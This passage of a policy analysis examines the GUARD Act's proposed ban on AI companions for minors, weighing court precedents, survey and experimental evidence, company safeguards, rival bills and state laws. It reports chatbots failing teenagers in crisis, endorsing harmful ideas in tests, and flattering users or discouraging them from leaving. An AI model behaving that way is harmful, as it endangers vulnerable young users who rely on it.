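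Opponents of the GUARD Act rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, and its best studies found small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. The state also argued that the law helped parents, but the Court doubted that a state could punish companies for speaking to children just in case their parents disapproved.

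Companion apps have much in common with video games. In the Garcia case, Character Technologies likened its characters to the computer-controlled ones in games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). If the comparison holds, Congress would need much better evidence of harm than a handful of lawsuits to justify a ban.

Supporters can cite a newer precedent, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Court applied only intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that governments may already keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, that this power includes asking for proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental.

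Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) that *Paxton* and other recent rulings greatly weaken the companies' position. He says chatbots deserve less protection than social media because they are interactive services that respond to one person, not public squares. NetChoice answers that *Paxton* was a narrow ruling about material that minors had no right to see.

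NetChoice has the stronger argument on the ban itself. A sympathetic conversation about bullying is not obscene for a 15-year-old, and if she has a right to it, Congress cannot use the ban to justify the age check, because the ban itself needs justifying. *Paxton* would apply quite well to a law that required age checks only for chatbots offering sexual role-play. Thayer's own examples of permissible rules are account creation, age verification, parental oversight and transparency, all milder than a ban.

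The committee's amended definition may make the bill harder to defend in court. A court would have to consider whether the chatbot shows affection and whether the user discloses emotions, which both depend on the content of their messages. ITIF argues for similar reasons that the amended bill is not content-neutral. The government could reply that a simulated relationship is a product feature, whatever the conversation is about. That argument is reasonable for a character that tries to stop the user from leaving, but weaker for a chatbot that only gives a kind reply.

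These arguments assume that a chatbot's output is speech. In the Garcia case, Character Technologies argued that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. In May 2025, Judge Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, Claims Journal reported. But she let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights.

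Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* quotes this phrase and calls her analysis cursory. FIRE asked for an immediate review of the ruling, but the case settled before an appeals court could decide the question. Other judges are free to disagree with her.

FIRE argues that the First Amendment protects the developer who designs a chatbot and the user who writes to it, even though software composes the answer. It does not claim that the software itself has rights. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* pointed out that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Courts seem unlikely to accept that, so they will probably have to give the output some protection, even if they let families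 sue over particular replies.

FIRE's complaints about the GUARD Act are partly out of date. In an article published on 8 May, after the committee vote, Coleman attacked a rule against chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain things, but the committee had already narrowed that wording. His objection to compulsory disclaimers still applies. Courts are often lenient about plain factual notices, such as one telling users that they are talking to software. The notice about professional services is more debatable, since an assistant that answers medical questions all day would have to keep telling people that it provides no medical services.

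Courts in 2026 have disagreed about how far governments may regulate social media. On 18 June, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can use social media. Judge Eric Clay found that the law survived strict scrutiny. He accepted research linking social media to depression and poor body image, even though much of it showed only correlation, and distinguished *Brown* partly because Ohio had not restricted any particular subject matter. The ruling reversed a victory that NetChoice had listed as permanent in its April letter, eight weeks earlier.

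Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objects that Judge Clay did not make Ohio show the direct causal link that *Brown* requires. Only Clay reasoned this way. Judge Alice Batchelder agreed with the result but wrote separately, and Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, concluding that the law failed strict scrutiny.

Congress could rely on Clay's relaxed view of the evidence, but his reasoning offers much less support for a ban. He upheld the Ohio law because parental consent was a "marginal burden" and because involving parents would itself reduce the harm. The GUARD Act gives parents no role, and its total ban is more than a marginal burden.

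Also in June, a federal judge in Nebraska blocked age-verification and parental-consent rules for social media as probable violations of both users' and companies' rights. He left in place a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor their child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). But in August, a judge in California refused to block a law on addictive feeds, holding that a personalised feed is not speech but a "mirror" of the user's own interests (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Supporters of the GUARD Act could say the same of a companion that adapts to its user, though a companion produces new sentences, which look a lot more like speech than a ranking of other people's posts does.

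On these precedents, the ban is the part of the bill most likely to fall, though the severability clause could save the rest.

### Parental choice and lost benefits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, criticised the amended bill for giving parents no say and for treating a 13-year-old the same as a 16-year-old. ITIF says companions can serve as tutors, coaches or therapists, and that teenagers can practise social skills with them under less pressure than in person. EFF gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

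That parent could still get around the ban by verifying their own age and handing over the phone. But the company would then treat the child as an adult and switch off any protections it had built for younger users. With a formal consent route, the company would at least know that it was talking to a child.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, worries more about skills. Its associate policy director, Aden Hizkias, told Medill that a generation without access to these tools would not learn to use them. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called for changes to the ban immediately after voting for the bill, citing the results of the Alpha School in his state, which teaches with AI. Both arguments are stronger against a ban on all chatbots than against a ban on companions, which would still allow a maths tutor that sticks to maths. In August, the Computer & Communications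 Industry Association raised similar concerns about parental choice, but in response to three other bills (CCIA, 2026).

Supporters reply that parental consent would not have helped the parents who testified, because a parent who approves an app cannot know what it will later write to the child. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* describes a girl named Juliana who confided in Character.AI bots for weeks. When she told a bot that she was going to write a suicide letter, it did not direct her to emergency services or suggest that she talk to her parents. She died soon afterwards.

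Research offers some support to both sides. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Among users, 31 percent found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, and a third had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. But 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with companions.

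ITIF writes that most young people use companions as tools and do not confuse them with friends. The survey only partly supports this, since 46 percent said they saw companions mainly as tools. It also shows that a ban would affect many teenagers, most of whom report nothing like what happened to Sewell Setzer.

McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those said it had helped. But people can find bad advice helpful, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may give them such advice.

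Experiments are better at showing cause, but the main ones recruited adults. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found that a short session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. But in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who chose to use it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more.

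The evidence on emergencies is worse for companions. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as troubled teenagers to ten therapy and companion bots. The bots endorsed a harmful idea, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month, 19 of the 60 times he proposed one. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster et al., 2025) tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenage crises, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General assistants responded appropriately 83 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for companions.

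These tests used scripted messages and 2025 models, and the companies have changed their products since. Still, such a large gap supports the sponsors' decision to treat companions differently from other chatbots. It also makes the vague definition more dangerous. If a company bars minors from its general assistant because some of them confide in it, a teenager in crisis could lose access to the kind of chatbot that did much better in the tests.

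## The case for safeguards short of a ban: company measures, rival bills and state laws

Many opponents of a ban agree with Hawley that chatbots can harm children. They would let minors keep using chatbots but limit what the chatbots may do, how much they remember and how long a child can talk to them. ITIF's version, set out in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), relies on transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Others want much stricter rules. New York's newest law comes close to banning companions for minors but still lets minors use chatbots for other things.

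### What the companies changed

Character.AI adopted the strictest limits of any company. On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that cap. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company said it would identify under-age users with its own age-estimation software and outside age-checking tools. It attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, and it was probably preparing a change this large before the bill appeared.

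A companion company can impose its own ban, though Character.AI did so only after Garcia had sued it and the FTC had demanded answers. The company is now bankrupt, and no federal law would require a buyer to keep the restriction.

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and gave their parents some control. Its parental controls, launched on 29 September 2025, link a parent's account to a teenager's. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory, voice mode and image generation. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it finds signs of acute distress. Both must agree to the link. The teenager can end it, but the parent then gets a notice.

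Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, tested the controls that October and got round them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he used a linked teenage account to write about self-harm, the alert took about a day to arrive. That delay may be too long for a teenager in immediate danger, even if it is short enough to help one whose despair builds up over months.

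In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. If the software classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic content and sexual or romantic role-play. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age. Age estimation makes Fowler's trick less useful, because it also covers accounts that no parent has linked.

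Meta announced in the same month that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. The suspension covered accounts with a teenager's birth date and accounts that Meta's software flagged as probably belonging to teenagers. Teenagers could still use the company's general assistant. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* had suggested in September 2025 that some companies were tightening their rules to ward off federal regulation. The GUARD Act did not exist then, so the general threat of a law may have mattered more than this bill.

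Character.AI and Meta took companion chatbots away from teenagers, while OpenAI tried to make a general assistant safer. The GUARD Act's sponsors want to distinguish between companions and general assistants in roughly the same way. But the companies can change their policies whenever they like, and only they know how many teenagers their software fails to identify.

### Three rival bills in Congress

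Three other bills would put safeguards into federal law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote on 5 August 2026. The House passed the KIDS Act, a broader online safety package, on 29 June. The three bills differ from the GUARD Act most in how a company would learn a user's age and what parents could decide.

| Bill | Who is covered | How the company learns a user's age | What parents may decide | Who enforces |
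|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (amended bill) | AI companions, which all minors lose | Age verification of every user | Nothing | US Attorney General; state attorneys general, for injunctions only |
| CHATBOT Act (as introduced) | Services whose main function is a chatbot | No required check; duties apply if the company knows, or should know, that the user is a minor | Whether a child may have an account, for how long each day and with how much memory | FTC and state attorneys general |
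| Youth AI Privacy Act (committee substitute) | Chatbots that simulate interpersonal interaction | Same as the CHATBOT Act | Whether the chatbot may remember for longer, up to 30 days | FTC, state attorneys general and parents |
| KIDS Act (as passed by the House) | Online platforms, including chatbots | No explicit check; duties depend on knowledge | Settings in new parental controls | Federal and state officials |

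Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act with the Democrat Brian Schatz and two other senators on 28 April, two days before he voted for the GUARD Act and asked for changes to its ban. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. A teenager could have an individual account, but only after the company had notified a parent and obtained verifiable consent. Companies would have to close minors' existing accounts that did not meet these requirements.

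In a family account, a parent could limit the child's time, turn off notifications and rewards, and choose how long the chatbot remembers what the child writes. The parent could also read every conversation. This access would let a parent see messages like those Adam Raine sent to ChatGPT. It would also expose a teenager who asks a chatbot about abuse at home or being gay, and the bill as introduced makes no exception for such conversations.

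Every setting would start at its "most protective level", which is easy to apply to notifications but much harder to apply to time limits, because the most protective limit, taken literally, is zero minutes. The problem would be worse for a teenager whose parents consented to an individual account but never opened a family account, because the time limit would be fixed at the default.

The committee approved a stronger version. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and, only if the minor has a family account, notify the parents. Adam was 16, so his parents could have approved ChatGPT for homework, declined the family account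 and never received a warning.

The bill's coverage has gaps too. As introduced, it applies only to services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot. ChatGPT and Character.AI clearly qualify, but Meta could argue that Instagram does not, even though the leaked guidelines concerned Meta's chatbots. The consent rule for teenagers applies only when they create an account, so it would not cover a teenager who used a chatbot without an account.

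Some supporters of a ban also back the CHATBOT Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which celebrated the GUARD Act's committee vote, as a supporter. Congress could in principle pass both bills, barring minors from companion chatbots and requiring a parent's consent for general assistants.

The Youth AI Privacy Act, by the Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey, would restrict the features that make a chatbot feel like a friend. The substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would bar chatbots from sending minors push notifications, starting conversations with them, rewarding frequent use or displaying the typing bubbles that appear when a person is writing back. Companies could not advertise to minors, profile them or train models on their data. Parents could sue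 for damages, a right the GUARD Act does not give them.

Its most unusual rule limits memory. A chatbot could use a minor's personal data only within the current session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. If a 15-year-old talks to the role-play pirate captain only at nine every evening, each session would end before the next conversation, and the chatbot could no longer use her data from the night before. If she also writes before school and in the afternoon, so that no gap reaches 12 hours, it could use her data for up to three days. With a parent's consent the limit could rise to 30 days, though Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) describes 30 days as the default. The committee adopted four further amendments, by Cruz, Ted Budd and Cynthia Lummis, so the details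 may have changed.

This would weaken a simulated relationship without anyone having to define one. In *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its allies praise the bill for preventing an open-ended memory of a child's past conversations. According to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026), Cruz argued in committee that parents should be able to allow longer memory because it helps with activities such as learning a language.

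Limiting a chatbot's memory could also make it less safe. Adam Raine's messages grew darker over months, and a system with access to only the last three days of messages cannot detect such a change. The substitute lets companies process a minor's messages to identify and address risks of harm, but its memory rule still bars old personal data from affecting a reply. A company could perhaps use week-old messages to decide whether to warn a parent, but not to make the chatbot answer more carefully.

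The KIDS Act passed the House by 267 votes to 117. It would require parental controls for chatbots, games and messaging, and "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Shortly before the vote, its sponsors dropped a requirement for verifiable parental consent. The bill faces strong opposition in the Senate, including from Blumenthal, because it lacks a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sponsors the Senate's rival Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), called the House's version of her bill "toothless".

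All three bills avoid an explicit duty to verify ages, but that may not spare users from age checks. EFF's Joe Mullin argued that the KIDS Act would push platforms to collect licences, passports or face scans, because they would have to work out which users were teenagers before anyone sued. The objection also applies to the CHATBOT Act, which covers companies with knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* calls age verification a precondition for access under that bill. The bill's text contradicts this, although a cautious company might require verification anyway.

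A less cautious company could accept any birth date a user typed. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 and never mentioned school might leave no evidence of being a minor, and would get none of the protections. Supporters of the GUARD Act can fairly say that safeguards for minors work only if companies identify which users are minors, which involves much of the loss of privacy that opponents of a ban want to avoid.

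### State laws: from disclosure to restricted features

States began with disclosure and crisis protocols. New York's first companion law, passed in May 2025, requires companies to tell users that a companion is not human and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline, as WSKG (2025) reported. The law applies to adults as well as minors. It was in effect by November, when Governor Kathy Hochul reminded companies of their duties in an open letter, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

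California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, still allows minors to use companions but requires similar protocols for suicide and self-harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them periodically to take a break and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them.

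Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other harms. Newsom warned that such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors. His worry was reasonable, because no company can guarantee that a chatbot that writes free text will never encourage such harms.

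By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of law on chatbot safety, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The two most comprehensive laws came that autumn and go well beyond notices and hotlines.

California's Adam's Law (SB 1119), signed on 10 September, limits the time that minors can spend with chatbots. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents and could face legal liability for failing to act, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Cruz's description of the CHATBOT Act's duty to notify mentions a family account, but Lecher's description of this rule does not. OpenAI supported the law and said it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". The parents of the law's namesake are suing OpenAI,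 so the company has obvious reasons to say this, but its support also suggests that it considers the rules workable.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Hochul signed on 28 October, instead lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not present itself to a minor as a person or character who is alive or has human emotions. It may not imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, offer personal opinions or encourage secrecy. It also may not use health or other personal information that the user gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The law covers nearly any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, except narrow customer-service and technical tools.

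Under this law, the pirate captain could no longer tell a 15-year-old that he had missed her. The girl who tells her homework assistant about bullies could still get a sympathetic reply and help with algebra, but the assistant could not ask her the next evening whether things had improved. New York would therefore remove most of the features that define a companion chatbot while avoiding the GUARD Act's most damaging side effect, the possible loss of general assistants.

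Common Sense Media, which opposes the use of AI companions by anyone under 18, helped develop the New York bill with the state attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the group's founder, Jim Steyer, called the resulting law the strongest of its kind in the country.

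A drawback of the New York law is that adults who want a companion with a personality will have to pass an age check, because companies may offer the listed features only to users they have determined to be adults. Companies must offer at least one method that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must delete the data immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. Those terms protect privacy better than the GUARD Act's, though the accuracy of facial age estimation for people around 18 remains a problem.

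Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of the 12 categories are so broad that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutoring chatbot that writes "great work", for example, might count as flattering a student. Rules against opinions and flattery also seem to regulate the content of speech, so companies could bring much the same First Amendment challenge that the GUARD Act would face. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a tenth of the GUARD Act's maximum.

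### Google and the drafting of state bills

The companies have tried to shape these laws as well as comply with them. NPR reported in September 2026 that Google was helping to write state chatbot laws while pushing for loopholes. According to McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, companies were trying to draft the safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

Small differences in wording can have that effect. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares similar bills in several states and finds careful limits on when the rules for children apply. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and the disclosure rules in Arizona's protected only "an account holder who is a minor". Some safety advocates argue that a company could suspect a user was 14 and still owe that user nothing, for instance because the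 user had never registered. Companies whose general assistants work without an account would benefit most.

Google's public position is milder than the New York law. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for federal rules on disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards for minors, and protocols that pause a conversation about self-harm and direct the user to help. It also calls for "evidence-backed AI interaction guidelines", a vague phrase that could cover almost any rule.

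Companies commonly lobby for narrow rules, and their technical knowledge often helps legislators. But this lobbying weakens the claim that safeguards are simply a more precise alternative to a ban, because precise rules give companies more places to insert an exemption. New York's legislature largely closed the knowledge loophole by requiring companies to check any user's age before offering them the prohibited features.

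### Preemption

Whether state safeguards survive depends partly on the federal government. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that aimed to replace varied state AI laws with one national policy. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He also asked White House advisers to draft legislation that would override state AI laws.

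Under the order, this legislation should not override otherwise lawful state protections for children, but the parts about lawsuits and funding contain no such exemption. The administration could therefore challenge New York's law without contradicting the order, though it would be politically awkward to sue over a law that stops chatbots from flirting with teenagers. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

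The federal bills on children and chatbots would mostly allow stricter state laws. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the KIDS Act's final text, called it "a floor, not the ceiling", and the compromise changed the bill to permit stronger state rules. Markey's substitute, much like the GUARD Act, preserves state laws that are at least as protective. The CHATBOT Act as introduced overrides only state laws that conflict with it, and expressly protects stricter laws for "children". It defines a child as someone under 13, so stricter state rules for teenagers would lack that protection and would survive only if they did not conflict with the Act.

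Broader AI legislation is a greater threat to the state laws. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing KOSA, federal age verification and a law on digital replicas of people, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) reported that a House draft that month would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A rule on how a chatbot talks to a child could arguably count as regulating either development or use. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

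People who agree that children need protection disagree about whether Congress should override state laws. Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork that is hard to comply with and fails to protect children. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that passing something "mediocre or weak" and then overriding the states was a "nonstarter". Weiss's objection is stronger now than in 2025, because Congress would be replacing restrictions in California and New York as well as disclosure rules.

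None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. New York's restrictions take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the current Congress ends. Even if Congress passed the GUARD Act in its last weeks, companies would have to comply with New York's law for about six months before the federal ban began.
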